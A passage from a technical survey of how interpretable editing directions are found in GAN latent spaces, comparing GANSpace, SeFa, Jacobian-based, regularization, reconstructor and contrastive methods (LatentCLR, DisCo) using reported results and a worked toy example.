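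In practice the agreement was imperfect. Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization*, also took the right singular vectors of the first-layer weights and compared them with GANSpace's directions on BigGAN. The GANSpace directions were not perpendicular, and several repeated the same effect. Over the first 50 directions, steps along the singular vectors changed the image 64 percent more than equally long steps along GANSpace's directions, by a standard measure of perceived difference. Approximation errors in GANSpace's sample-based estimates may explain part of the gap.

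Computing directions from the generator's weights is much faster than GANSpace. Shen and Zhou report less than a second per model for SeFa, while Härkönen and colleagues needed about two minutes to run GANSpace on StyleGAN and an hour and a half on BigGAN. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues measured 14 hours for GANSpace on BigGAN, most of it for the regression, against 0.3 seconds for their own method. The difference matters less because researchers run the computation only once per model, and for StyleGAN a person will spend far longer than two minutes looking through the directions. SeFa's more useful advantage is that it needs only a weight matrix, so researchers can also try it on generators of molecules.

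### Where large effects are a poor guide

Directions of high variance are not always meaningful. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), which applies a similar decomposition to the internal vectors of image-recognition models, warns that its components maximize variance and may not be semantic. A factor that matters to people can also cause little change in the generator. SeFa found no separate direction for eyeglasses in the face model PGGAN, which Shen and Zhou attribute to glasses causing little variation.

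Their measurements also show that one direction can change several attributes. They moved 2,000 faces along each direction and had a separately trained network score the attributes before and after. The direction they used for gender raised the gender score by 0.55 and the age score by 0.46. It was also their best direction for eyeglasses, but it raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.09. The labelled method of Shen and colleagues reached 0.24 for eyeglasses, though its direction also raised the gender score by 0.37. On head pose the two methods were almost equal, at 0.51 without labels and 0.53 with them.

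Some failures come from the generator's training data, and a better ranking would not remove them. Härkönen and colleagues found that turning a dog's head often also opened its mouth, and that a direction for wrinkles made adults look older but had no significant effect on a child's face. Their face model had no direction that moved the face sideways, because its training photographs were carefully aligned.

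Requiring directions to be perpendicular may do less harm in real generators than in the toy generator, where it rules out the clean pair. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) fitted directions for labelled attributes on samples balanced so that attributes such as age and glasses occurred together no more often than by chance. The directions came out nearly perpendicular, which the paper suggests may explain why GANSpace works. But two random directions in a 512-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models* (2021) found that some directions in GANs matched a single factor almost perfectly, a result it called surprising and in need of a theoretical explanation. Clean straight directions do exist, but choosing directions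 by variance or weight size doesn't guarantee finding them.

SeFa is also limited because it measures the effect of a step only after the first transformation, and later layers may amplify or cancel that effect. *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) treats SeFa as the first-layer special case of a condition on the generator's Jacobian.

### Curved paths and space-filling curves

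One reason that large steps spoil images is that codes drawn from a bell curve in many dimensions nearly all have about the same length, so a long straight step leads to codes that the generator rarely saw in training. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues instead rotate the code toward the direction v while keeping its length:

z(θ) = ‖z₀‖(u cos θ + v sin θ)

Here u is the unit vector along the part of the starting code z₀ that is perpendicular to v. The path ends where the code points entirely along v. Before that, every other coordinate shrinks, which causes other changes in the image. Zooming in on a dog also moved it to the center of the picture, where BigGAN's large dogs usually are. A smaller circle, which changes the code only along v and the direction with the weakest effect, reduced the average sideways shift to 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for the other paths, but it also zoomed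 slightly less.

Vali and Bäckström gave up perpendicular axes altogether. Their method, space-filling vector quantization, fits one long bent line through the cloud of w vectors. The line has N corner points c₁, c₂ and so on up to c_N, and training adjusts them as follows. For each pair of neighboring corners, the method picks a random point on the segment between them:

(1 − λ)cᵢ + λcᵢ₊₁, with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1

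The method finds the picked point nearest to a sampled w and moves the corners to reduce the squared distance between them. The points can fall anywhere along a segment, so the whole segment has to lie close to real codes, not just its ends. Training starts with four corners and repeatedly doubles their number, placing each new corner very close to an existing one so that it starts inside the cloud.

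Each segment then gives a candidate direction, cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ. These N − 1 directions can meet at any angle, and there can be more of them than the space has dimensions. A user generates the image at each corner and looks for neighbors that differ in one respect. If two neighboring faces differ mainly in how far the head is turned, their segment is a candidate direction for head rotation, and the user can add it to other codes at chosen layers.

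This gives the user a hint about each direction before testing it, but the user still has to inspect the directions. Vali and Bäckström found rotation with 4 corners, gender with 32 and age with 64, while they found smile, hair color and baldness with 4,096. With four corners, the segment for gender was almost perpendicular to the two for rotation, so for the largest factors the line's directions were much the same as PCA's.

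The researchers compared the methods on StyleGAN2 faces by moving each of 1,000 starting codes 20 steps each way along a direction. Trained networks scored seven attributes in every image, and the researchers correlated each score with the step number. The table gives the intended attribute's share of the total correlation, so a value of 1 would mean that no other measured attribute correlated with the step number.

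| Intended change | GANSpace | SeFa | Space-filling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Age | not compared | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Smile | 0.005 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Head rotation | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

No method was best for every attribute. GANSpace was best on rotation, one of the largest sources of variance, but its direction for smiling mostly changed age. Twenty people who ranked edited images clearly preferred the space-filling line for five of seven changes, including smile and age, and rated it about equal to the best alternative on rotation and gender. Shen and Zhou had previously compared SeFa with GANSpace on an earlier StyleGAN, and users preferred SeFa in 59 percent of cases. In both studies the researchers were testing their own method, and someone had to choose by hand which direction represented each attribute, so modest differences may reflect those choices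 as much as the methods used to find the directions.

Variance-based search is still used on newer models. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) applied GANSpace to a transformer-based GAN and showed the edited images. *PCA-VAE* (2026) builds PCA into an autoencoder, so its latent coordinates are perpendicular and ranked from the start. Its demonstration of meaningful edits varied only five coordinates on a single face.

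Other recent work edits the style codes directly. *GeoNaviDiff* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes one channel of StyleGAN2's style codes at a time, whereas a step in w would change many. The codes have thousands of channels, many with redundant effects, so an unsupervised method first groups those that alter the image in similar ways, and a vision-language model or a person keeps the meaningful groups. Such edits are more local because they can reach style codes that no single w produces. The paper's main comparison covers ten other systems but neither GANSpace nor SeFa, so it does not establish how much editing single channels improves on directions in w.

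## Directions from the generator's Jacobian

Jacobian methods can extend SeFa's search for strong effects from the generator's first layer to its output. However, the result holds only near one latent code, because the later layers respond differently at different codes.

### The strongest small step

For a small step ε from the code z along a unit vector v, the output changes by approximately

G(z + εv) − G(z) ≈ εJv

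Here J is the Jacobian at z, with one row for each output value and one column for each latent coordinate. The step that changes the output most is the one that makes Jv longest:

maximize ‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv, subject to vᵀv = 1

SeFa solves the same problem with a weight matrix in place of J, so the solution has the same form. The best direction, v₁, is the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue, which is also the top right singular vector of J. The length of Jv₁ is the top singular value, σ₁. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun derived directions this way in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement* (2018), finding each further direction by solving the same problem among the vectors perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

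The output changes along these directions are perpendicular too. Since JᵀJvⱼ = σⱼ²vⱼ, the inner product of two of them is

(Jvᵢ)ᵀ(Jvⱼ) = σⱼ²vᵢᵀvⱼ = 0

Ramesh and colleagues describe this kind of orthogonality as "a particularly restrictive form of distinctness". It means that different directions change the output in different ways, but each direction may still change several factors at once.

### Power iteration

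A generator with 512 latent coordinates that produces color images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has a Jacobian with about 1.6 billion entries. Fortunately, the software that trains neural networks can multiply J or Jᵀ by a vector without ever storing the matrix. Power iteration finds v₁ from such products alone:

1. Start with a random unit vector v.
2. Compute a = Jv, the change in the output along v.
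3. Compute b = Jᵀa.
4. Divide b by its length to get the new v, and return to step 2.

Each round multiplies v by JᵀJ. If the starting vector is c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, a round multiplies c₁ by σ₁² and c₂ by σ₂², so the part along v₁ soon dominates. This takes longer when the top two singular values are close. Removing the component along v₁ in every round gives v₂ instead. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) uses Lanczos iteration, a related method that finds several leading directions from the same kind of products.

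### Why the strongest direction mixes factors

The toy generator is linear, so J is the same at every code and equals the matrix from the SeFa example, with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Starting from (1, 0), three rounds of power iteration give (0.89, 0.45), (0.86, 0.51) and (0.85, 0.52), and further rounds converge to SeFa's top direction, (0.85, 0.53). The singular values of J are 2.29 and 0.87, the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, 5.24 and 0.76.

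The table compares the singular vectors with the two directions that each change a single factor, all scaled to length one.

| Direction | Change in size | Change in roundness | Length of the whole change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First singular vector (0.85, 0.53) | 2.23 | 0.53 | 2.29 |
| Second singular vector (0.53, −0.85) | 0.20 | −0.85 | 0.87 |
| Size only (1, 0) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Roundness only (−0.45, 0.89) | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

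Both pairs produce perpendicular changes in the output, but only the singular vectors are also perpendicular in the latent space. When the singular values differ, no other pair is perpendicular in both spaces, so the Jacobian method cannot return the clean pair. The two pairs would coincide only if the directions in which size and roundness rise fastest, (2, 1) and (0, 1), were perpendicular, which ordinary GAN training doesn't require.

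The strongest direction also depends on how one measures the output. Measuring roundness in units a tenth as large changes the second row of J to (0, 10) and moves the strongest direction to about (0.02, 1.00), but the clean directions stay the same. In an image generator, the rows of J are usually pixels, so a change to a large background can rank above a smile. Wang and Ponce instead measured changes in the features of an image-recognition network, which match human judgments of similarity better than pixels do. This can improve the ranking, but the directions are still perpendicular.

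The evidence on whether to require directions to be perpendicular is mixed. Voynov and Babenko, whose method can work with or without this requirement, generally found more directions without it, but on some data sets the perpendicular ones were more interesting.

SeFa and principal components agree on the outputs of a linear generator with Gaussian codes, just as they do on a linear layer. For the toy generator, the outputs' covariance matrix JJᵀ has rows (5, 1) and (1, 1), and their first principal component, (0.97, 0.23), is Jv₁ scaled to length one. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved a local version of this result in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*. If one draws codes from a narrow Gaussian around z and treats the network as approximately linear there, the principal components of its outputs are the left singular vectors of J.

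### Following a direction from code to code

In a real generator, the singular vectors change from one code to the next. Ramesh and colleagues therefore traced a curve through the latent space. They took a small step along the k-th singular vector, computed the k-th singular vector at the new code, reversed its sign if it pointed backward, and repeated this many times.

Some of these curves had a clear effect. In a GAN trained on bedrooms, the first turned the camera smoothly while the contents of the room stayed the same. But a singular vector's rank did not reliably indicate its effect. In a face GAN, the first curve changed the angle of the head from one starting face, gender from another, hair length from a third and hair color from a fourth. The effect could also change along a single curve. In a GAN trained on simple shapes, the first curve shrank a square, turned it into a heart, enlarged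 the heart and then began to rotate it. That model had only three latent coordinates for six factors, so some mixing was unavoidable.

The curves were slow to compute because the procedure calculated the whole of JᵀJ at every step. With 256 latent coordinates, as in the bedroom model, a curve of 180 steps requires about 46,000 products of JᵀJ with a vector. Choi and colleagues reported that the method took hours to find a direction for one image.

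Choi and colleagues' own method took about 0.05 seconds because it used only the Jacobian of the small network that turns z into w in StyleGAN2. The Jacobian's left singular vectors are directions in w. To follow one of them along a curve, they chose the singular vector at each new point that had the largest absolute inner product with the previous direction. This avoids a sudden change of direction when two singular values swap ranks.

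They compared these local directions with those of GANSpace and SeFa on 10,000 edited faces at each step size. All the methods did fairly well with small steps. With large ones, image quality dropped sharply for GANSpace and SeFa but much less for the local directions, and curves did better than straight lines. The method is fast, but like GANSpace, it doesn't account for what the rest of the generator does with w.

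### From local directions to global ones

A direction that works at only one code is of limited use for editing. Wang and Ponce tested how well directions found at one code carry over to others by computing JᵀJ at many codes in several GANs. They took the singular vectors from one code, measured how strongly the generator responded to them at another, and correlated these strengths, on a logarithmic scale, with the second code's own eigenvalues. The average correlation was 0.93 in BigGAN, 0.87 to 0.89 in the w space of StyleGAN models, and 0.64 to 0.73 in their z space.

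Choi and colleagues were less optimistic about w, concluding that the space is warped, which limits how well any fixed direction can work. They based this on the angles between the subspaces spanned by the leading local directions at different codes. These subspaces were much further apart for randomly chosen codes than for neighboring codes, though closer together than random subspaces would be.

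These findings are compatible, partly because the two studies used different Jacobians. Also, the eigenvalues span five to ten orders of magnitude, so the correlation mainly reflects which directions are strong and which are weak. It can stay high even if the strong directions rotate among themselves from one code to another. The generator would then have a fairly stable set of strong directions but no fixed axis for each factor.

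Wang and Ponce also found that the later layers of BigGAN strongly amplified the same directions as the early layers. This did not happen when they shuffled the network's weights, so this alignment between layers probably comes from training. It helps explain why SeFa works even though it analyzes only the first layer.

To get global directions, Wang and Ponce averaged JᵀJ over many codes and took the eigenvectors of the result. Averaging the singular vectors would be unreliable because v and −v are equally valid and could cancel out, whereas JᵀJ is the same for either sign.

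Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean*, averaged in two stages. They first looked for the subspace with the smallest total squared distance to the local subspaces, measuring distance by the angles between them, and then rotated the axes within it to match the local singular vectors as closely as possible. Applying the second stage to the subspaces found by GANSpace and SeFa also improved how well those methods separated attributes. The final axes are still perpendicular, so this procedure would not recover the toy generator's clean directions either.

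The strength of a direction's effect is also a poor predictor of whether people can interpret it. Wang and Ponce showed 185 people edits along the ten strongest directions, the ten weakest, and random directions perpendicular to the fifteen strongest. Participants noticed a change in 93.5 percent of cases for the strongest directions, 89.8 percent for the random ones and 48.5 percent for the weakest. The steps along the strongest directions were five to ten times smaller, and participants rated their effects as slightly more consistent across images than those of the random directions (6.7 against 6.4 out of 9). But they found the two kinds about equally hard to describe, with difficulty ratings of 4.9 and 4.8. The Jacobian thus helped to exclude directions with almost no effect, but it did not identify which visible changes were easier to describe.

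In some models, even a good local direction may suddenly stop working. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) maps two-dimensional slices of a diffusion model's latent space and identifies regions, or "phases", with abrupt changes in local geometry at their boundaries. A Jacobian computed in one region does not show whether a boundary is nearby.

### Training the coordinates to match the factors

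Another option is to change the generator so that its coordinates are already useful directions. Ramesh and colleagues added a penalty to GAN training that pushed the leading singular vectors toward the coordinate axes. On a data set of simple shapes, a classifier similar to the one behind the BetaVAE score reached 92 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent for β-VAE and 74 percent for InfoGAN. They had to train an encoder for this test, and its errors may have lowered their score. On faces, neighboring coordinates often shared an effect. In one model, the first three all changed hair darkness, and the next three affected smiling.

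*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* uses a simpler penalty, the sum of squared inner products between different columns of J. Each column is the output change caused by one coordinate, so the penalty is zero when these changes are all perpendicular to each other. The toy generator's columns, (2, 0) and (1, 1), have an inner product of 2. If its codes were instead expressed along the singular vectors, the columns would be (2.23, 0.53) and (0.20, −0.85). These are perpendicular, so the penalty would be zero even though each coordinate would still change both size and roundness.

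*The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) penalizes interactions between latent coordinates. The Hessian H contains the second derivatives of an output value, and its entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much the effect of coordinate i depends on coordinate j. For example, if a blob's size were z₁z₂, raising z₁ would enlarge the blob more when z₂ was high, and H₁₂ would be 1. The method sums the squared off-diagonal entries of H for each output value, and training reduces the largest sum.

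Computing every entry would be slow, so they estimated the penalty from random vectors v whose entries are +1 or −1. With two coordinates,

vᵀHv = H₁₁ + H₂₂ ± 2H₁₂

Only the last term depends on v, so the variance of vᵀHv over random choices of v shows how large the interaction is. Each value of vᵀHv can be estimated from three outputs:

[G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

This penalty favors coordinates whose effects are the same from many starting codes, which is one requirement for steering, but it does not require each coordinate to affect only one factor. The toy generator, for example, is entangled but incurs no penalty, because it is linear and all its second derivatives are zero.

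Peebles and colleagues tested the penalty on GANs with twelve latent coordinates. When the training images varied only in a cube's position along one axis, all but one coordinate became nearly inactive. When four factors varied, six coordinates remained active. In scenes with two objects, one coordinate changed the color of both, although their colors varied independently in the data.

Image quality often declined. On a mixture of shoe photographs and outline drawings, a measure of abrupt image changes was 554 after fine-tuning with the penalty, compared with 3,154 after equally long training without it. But the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images, worsened from 10.8 to 17.3. The penalty can also guide a search for perpendicular directions in an unchanged generator. In BigGAN, this search found directions for rotation,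 zoom and color, though extreme zooms sometimes also changed the background.

*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* argues that the Hessian penalty constrains each output value separately, while factors such as shape and rotation change many pixels together. In its example with four factors, the Hessian penalty left horizontal position spread over two coordinates. The paper's orthogonality penalty separated all four factors, although color took up two coordinates.

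### Confining an edit to a region

If a user can mark part of an image, the Jacobian can help keep an edit within it. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs*, computed one Jacobian for the pixels in the marked region and another for the rest of the image. They took a leading direction v for the region and removed every component that strongly affected the rest:

p = v − BBᵀv

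The columns of B are the leading singular vectors for the rest of the image. Zhu and colleagues decided how many to include by splitting JᵀJ into a low-rank matrix, which has only a few independent directions, and a sparse matrix, which they treated as noise.

When B has a single column, this is the same subtraction that Shen and colleagues applied to labelled directions. If size and roundness in the toy generator were two regions of an image, the subtraction would therefore recover the clean pair, unlike the singular vectors of the whole output.

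On StyleGAN2 faces, the projection reduced unwanted changes outside the region by 29 percent when closing the eyes and by 68 percent when closing the mouth. Directions computed from a single image also worked on others, closing the eyes or mouth in around 90 percent of 10,000 faces. Rough regions worked nearly as well as precise outlines. But the method could hardly close one eye without the other, and keeping the chin completely still made it almost impossible to open the mouth. Zhu and colleagues therefore allowed some change outside the region when an edit needed it.

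There is less basis for choosing how many directions to remove. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) varied the setting that controls the split and found that the estimated rank kept falling until the supposed noise was more than half as large as the original matrix. The rank therefore appears to depend more on the setting than on the generator.

Later work also used separate Jacobians for separate regions. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) searches for a direction that changes the chosen region strongly and the rest of the image very little. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) applies region Jacobians to the h-space of diffusion models. These methods need no attribute labels, but someone still has to choose the region, which makes them less open-ended than a search of the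 whole image. The user does not have to know in advance what will change inside the region.

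## Directions learned by telling their effects apart

A search for strong effects can return several directions that change the image in the same way. Voynov and Babenko (2020) counter this by training the directions together with a second network, the reconstructor, which receives the image before and after an edit and predicts which direction produced the change. Directions with similar effects cause wrong predictions, so training makes their effects more distinct.

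### The matrix and the reconstructor

The directions are the columns of a matrix A, which has one row for each latent coordinate and one column for each of K directions. The generator G stays fixed. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a latent code z, a direction number k between 1 and K, and a step size α between −6 and 6.
2. Generate the original image G(z) and the edited image G(z + αaₖ), where aₖ is column k of A.
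3. Give both images to the reconstructor, which outputs a guess k̂ for the direction and a guess α̂ for the step size.
4. Adjust both the reconstructor and A to reduce the loss

L = L_cl(k, k̂) + λL_r(α, α̂), with λ = 0.25

The classification term L_cl is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the reconstructor gives the correct direction. With 120 directions, it is about 4.8 when the reconstructor gives every direction equal probability and 0.1 when it gives the correct one a probability of 90 percent. The shift term L_r is the absolute difference between α and α̂. Since the loss depends on A through the generated images, training can reduce the loss by changing the directions as well as by improving the reconstructor.

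The shift term discourages directions that turn every image into the same picture, which would be very easy to recognize. Suppose a direction produced one fixed picture for every positive step and another for every negative step. The reconstructor would always identify the direction, but it could determine only the sign of the step. Its best estimates of the step would be 3 and −3, with an average error of about 1.5, which would add about 0.37 to the loss. A direction along which the image keeps changing avoids this penalty.

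The shift term did not keep the columns of A from growing very long, because a long column leads nearly every code to the same image, which makes its direction easy to recognize. Voynov and Babenko therefore divided each column by its length, which also makes α the actual distance moved. A stricter version also made the columns perpendicular, which limits K to the number of latent coordinates. They used perpendicular columns for anime faces and BigGAN, and only unit-length columns for handwritten digits and celebrity faces.

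### Results on four generators

Voynov and Babenko scored the directions in three ways, including reconstructor accuracy, the share of edits for which the reconstructor predicts the correct direction. For comparison, they trained reconstructors on random directions and on the coordinate axes, keeping those directions fixed.

Eleven assessors, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision, gave a direction 1 if they found it consistent and easy to interpret, and 0 otherwise. The human rating is the average of their marks.

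The naturalness score measures whether the factor a direction changes also varies in real images. A classifier learns to separate generated images shifted by +6 from those shifted by −6, and then sorts real images into the same two groups. A second classifier learns from the sorted real images, and the score is its accuracy on the shifted generated images. If the direction changes something that does not occur in real images, the sorting should be close to arbitrary and the second classifier should have low accuracy.

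Each cell in the table gives the values for random directions, coordinate axes and learned directions, in that order.

| Images | K | Reconstructor accuracy | Human rating | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.46 / 0.48 / 0.88 | 0.06 / 0.00 / 0.47 | 0.87 / 0.87 / 0.95 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.99 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 0.82 / 0.84 |
| Celebrity faces | 200 | 0.60 / 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.29 / 0.22 / 0.30 | 0.56 / 0.59 / 0.66 |
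| BigGAN photographs | 120 | 0.76 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.19 / 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.65 / 0.71 |

The learned directions had the highest reconstructor accuracy on every generator, as expected, since training optimizes it. The human ratings are more informative. They rose a lot on digits, where one direction changed several factors at the start of training and only stroke thickness at the end. On celebrity faces, however, the learned directions scored 0.30 and random ones 0.29. On BigGAN, the learned directions scored 0.69 and the coordinate axes 0.66. If the sets were equally large, these gaps amount to about two directions in 200 and four in 120, respectively.

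On BigGAN, the average rating does not fully reflect how varied the learned directions were. Among the interpretable learned directions, 45 percent changed geometry, 35 percent texture and 20 percent color. Only 17 percent of the interpretable coordinate axes changed geometry. Among the interpretable random directions, 84 percent did, and all of those changes were zooms.

The naturalness score did not track the human rating well. On BigGAN it was 0.71 for both learned and random directions, although assessors found 69 percent of the learned directions and 19 percent of the random ones interpretable. Voynov and Babenko used the score to sort directions before inspecting them by hand, which took one person about ten minutes for 128 directions.

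### How many directions, and how much weight on the step

Choosing K turned out to matter a great deal on BigGAN:

| K | Reconstructor accuracy | Human rating | Interpretable directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 5 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 9 |
| 60 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 23 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 68 |
| 120 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 83 |

With 15 directions, the reconstructor was almost never wrong, yet only 5 of the directions were interpretable. Voynov and Babenko explain that a small set is easy to tell apart even when the factors are mixed, so training does little to separate them. Larger sets often contained duplicates. On digits, raising the number of directions from 16 to 128 increased the number of interpretable ones from 8 to 59, while the rating fell only from 0.50 to 0.46.

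On digits, reducing λ from 0.25 to 0 left reconstructor accuracy at 0.88 but cut the human rating from 0.47 to 0.27, because some directions collapsed to a fixed image. With λ = 2, the rating fell to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.75. At that setting, many directions had similar effects, such as zooming, presumably because the step size is easy to infer from how far an image has zoomed.

### The direction that removes backgrounds

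The BigGAN direction that fades out backgrounds was useful for saliency detection, the task of marking the pixels that belong to the main object. Voynov and Babenko moved generated images along this direction and labelled as background every pixel that turned nearly white. They discarded images where the object covered less than 5 percent or more than half of the picture, and trained a segmentation network on the rest. On ECSSD, a benchmark of real photographs, the network's masks differed from human-made masks by an average of 0.099 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This result was competitive with other methods that used only category labels for whole images.

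The direction does not work on all kinds of images. In pictures of coral reefs, which have no clear foreground, it blanked the whole image. A person also had to find it among the 120 candidates, and BigGAN had been trained on images labelled by category.

Voynov, Morozov and Babenko (2020), in *Object Segmentation Without Labels with Large-Scale Generative Models*, removed both kinds of supervision by using BigBiGAN, a related model trained without category labels, and choosing the direction automatically. For each of 120 candidate directions, they fitted two color transformations and approximated every pixel's change with whichever fitted better. Among the 70 percent of directions with the best fit, they chose the one whose two transformations differed most. This direction brightened the object and darkened the background.

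The resulting masks overlapped the human ones slightly better than the earlier method's did. On ECSSD, the shared area divided by the total area covered by both masks was 0.684, compared with 0.648. On two other benchmarks, the overlap improved but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell a little. Much of the gain came from sampling images similar to real photographs and filtering out bad masks; without these steps, the overlap on ECSSD was 0.626. The automatic choice works only because the researchers could specify beforehand what a segmenting direction should do to pixels, and most of the factors people care about have no comparable formula.

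### LatentCLR: contrasting changes inside the generator

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, kept the goal of distinguishable effects but dropped the reconstructor. They measured each edit by the change it causes in the features at a chosen layer of the generator:

fᵢᵏ = h(zᵢ + αdₖ) − h(zᵢ)

Here h is the generator up to that layer, zᵢ is one of N starting codes and dₖ is one of K directions. A contrastive objective makes changes from the same direction similar and changes from different directions dissimilar:

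loss = −log [ Σ exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼᵏ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(fᵢᵏ, fⱼˡ)/τ) ]

The numerator sums over the other starting codes j, with the direction unchanged, and the denominator sums over all codes and all other directions l. The function sim is cosine similarity, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss responds to it.

Suppose there are two codes and two directions, τ = 1, and each direction has the same effect on both codes. LatentCLR's loss is −log(e/2e) = 0.69 if the two directions have the same effect, −log(e/2) = −0.31 if their effects are perpendicular, and −1.31 if their effects are opposite. With a fixed positive step, zooming in and zooming out can therefore be learned as two directions. The reconstructor method discourages this by using steps of both signs. A positive step along d is the same edit as a negative step along −d, so the reconstructor could not identify which direction produced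 it. With many directions, LatentCLR's effects cannot all be opposite to one another, and the loss favors roughly perpendicular ones.

LatentCLR can also learn a small network that chooses a different direction for each starting code, but then there is no single fixed vector that can easily be reused. On StyleGAN2 faces, such networks produced three different kinds of smile. WarpedGANSpace extends the reconstructor idea in a similar way. *ContraCLIP* (2022) describes it as learning curved paths whose effects a second network can easily distinguish.

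Yüksel and colleagues trained 32 directions in BigGAN on a single category, a songbird called the bulbul, in about 20 minutes. Many also worked on other categories. One direction that made the bird sit on a branch also made a bulldog sit or stand, depending on the sign of the step.

They asked 100 people whether the edits were semantically meaningful. On average, participants answered "yes" for 14.4 directions, "maybe" for 10.0 and "no" for 6.2. The paper reports that people found 82 percent of the directions meaningful, but this figure must include the "maybe" answers, since only 47 percent of answers were "yes".

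On StyleGAN2 faces, LatentCLR was about as good as GANSpace and SeFa at changing three attributes. For instance, it lowered the average smile score from 0.74 to 0.11, while GANSpace lowered it to 0.05 and SeFa to 0.50. The test scored only the intended attribute, so it does not show how much else changed.

### DisCo: contrasting changes in the finished image

Ren, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, applied a contrastive objective to finished images. Their method, DisCo, trains the directions together with an encoder E and represents each edit as

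v = |E(G(z + αd)) − E(G(z))|

The bars take the absolute value of each coordinate of the difference, so opposite edits that change the coordinates by equal amounts look the same. As in LatentCLR, training makes v similar for edits along the same direction and dissimilar for edits along different directions.

DisCo adds two rules. The first rewards edits that change only one coordinate of the encoder's output. Under the second, when edits along two supposedly different directions look almost identical, training treats them as a match instead of pushing them apart. On Shapes3D, a set of simple synthetic scenes, the MIG was 0.13 with neither rule, 0.30 with the first and 0.55 with both.

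Ren and colleagues also replaced the contrastive objective with a layer that predicts the direction and step size, as a reconstructor does. The MIG fell from 0.562 to 0.002, and the DCI score from 0.736 to 0.452. When they kept the contrastive objective but joined the encodings of the two images instead of subtracting them, the MIG was only 0.023, so the objective was not enough on its own. These tests used a single random seed.

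Over 25 runs per method on StyleGAN2 models, DisCo had the highest average MIG on all three data sets:

| Data set | GANSpace | SeFa | Reconstructor | DisCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D | 0.136 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.179 |
| Shapes3D | 0.121 | 0.307 | 0.168 | 0.512 |
| MPI3D | 0.163 | 0.183 | 0.097 | 0.222 |

DisCo's lead depends on the score used, since SeFa did better on FactorVAE for all three data sets (0.951 to 0.877 on Shapes3D, for example). DisCo trains its encoder jointly with the directions, whereas the other methods needed a separate encoder for this test, so the scores partly reflect the encoders. On real faces, Ren and colleagues used a score that is higher when a direction changes the intended attribute and leaves others alone. DisCo averaged 0.591 and the reconstructor method 0.549, but the latter was better at changing age.

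*Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, which Babenko co-wrote, also reported weak results for the reconstructor method. The method had the lowest MIG of four methods on three of four data sets. The paper suggests that searching for only ten directions may have hurt it, because it doesn't rank directions and so can't pick the best ten from a larger set. That explanation fits the BigGAN results, where small sets contained few interpretable directions.

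### Distinguishable is not the same as meaningful

In the toy generator, where size = 2z₁ + z₂ and roundness = z₂, the loss can reach zero even though a step along (0, 1) changes both size and roundness. A reconstructor that measured both factors exactly could always tell a step along (1, 0) from one along (0, 1) and work out the step size. The loss can also reach zero for any other two directions that do not lie on one line.

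Contrastive objectives impose stronger requirements, but they do not single out the clean pair either. Steps along (0, 1) change size and roundness by equal amounts with the same sign, and steps along (1, −1) change them by equal amounts with opposite signs. These changes are perpendicular, so if LatentCLR's features were size and roundness, its loss would be the same for this pair as for the clean pair. DisCo's encoder could rotate its coordinates so that each mixed change affected only one of them. The ambiguity that Locatello and colleagues described therefore also arises in the space of changes.

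A real generator can break the tie because it is not linear. Ren and colleagues argue that a clean direction changes the same factor at every latent code, even if the amount of change varies. Suppose one direction changes only the camera angle, by 2 units at one code and 1 at another, and a second direction changes only the color, by 1 unit at both. Written as (camera, color), the first direction's changes are (2, 0) and (1, 0), which have a cosine of 1. A direction that combines the two produces (2, 1) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.95. A contrastive objective penalizes the combined direction because its changes are less consistent from code to code.

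An experiment by Ren and colleagues supports this. With the directions held fixed, the trained encoder reached a loss of 0.550 for clean directions and 0.725 for mixtures of them. When they let the mixed directions change, the loss fell to 0.526, and they report that the directions became clean. But the argument depends on the factors' speeds varying differently across the latent space, and they acknowledge that no theory guarantees a disentangled solution.

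A more powerful encoder may weaken the preference for clean directions, because it can learn to recognize mixtures too. When Ren and colleagues replaced their encoder of 4 million parameters with one of 25.5 million, the MIG fell from 0.562 to 0.03. They take this as evidence that the larger network could tell mixed directions apart. However, its loss was also higher (0.725 against 0.550), so training may have failed instead.

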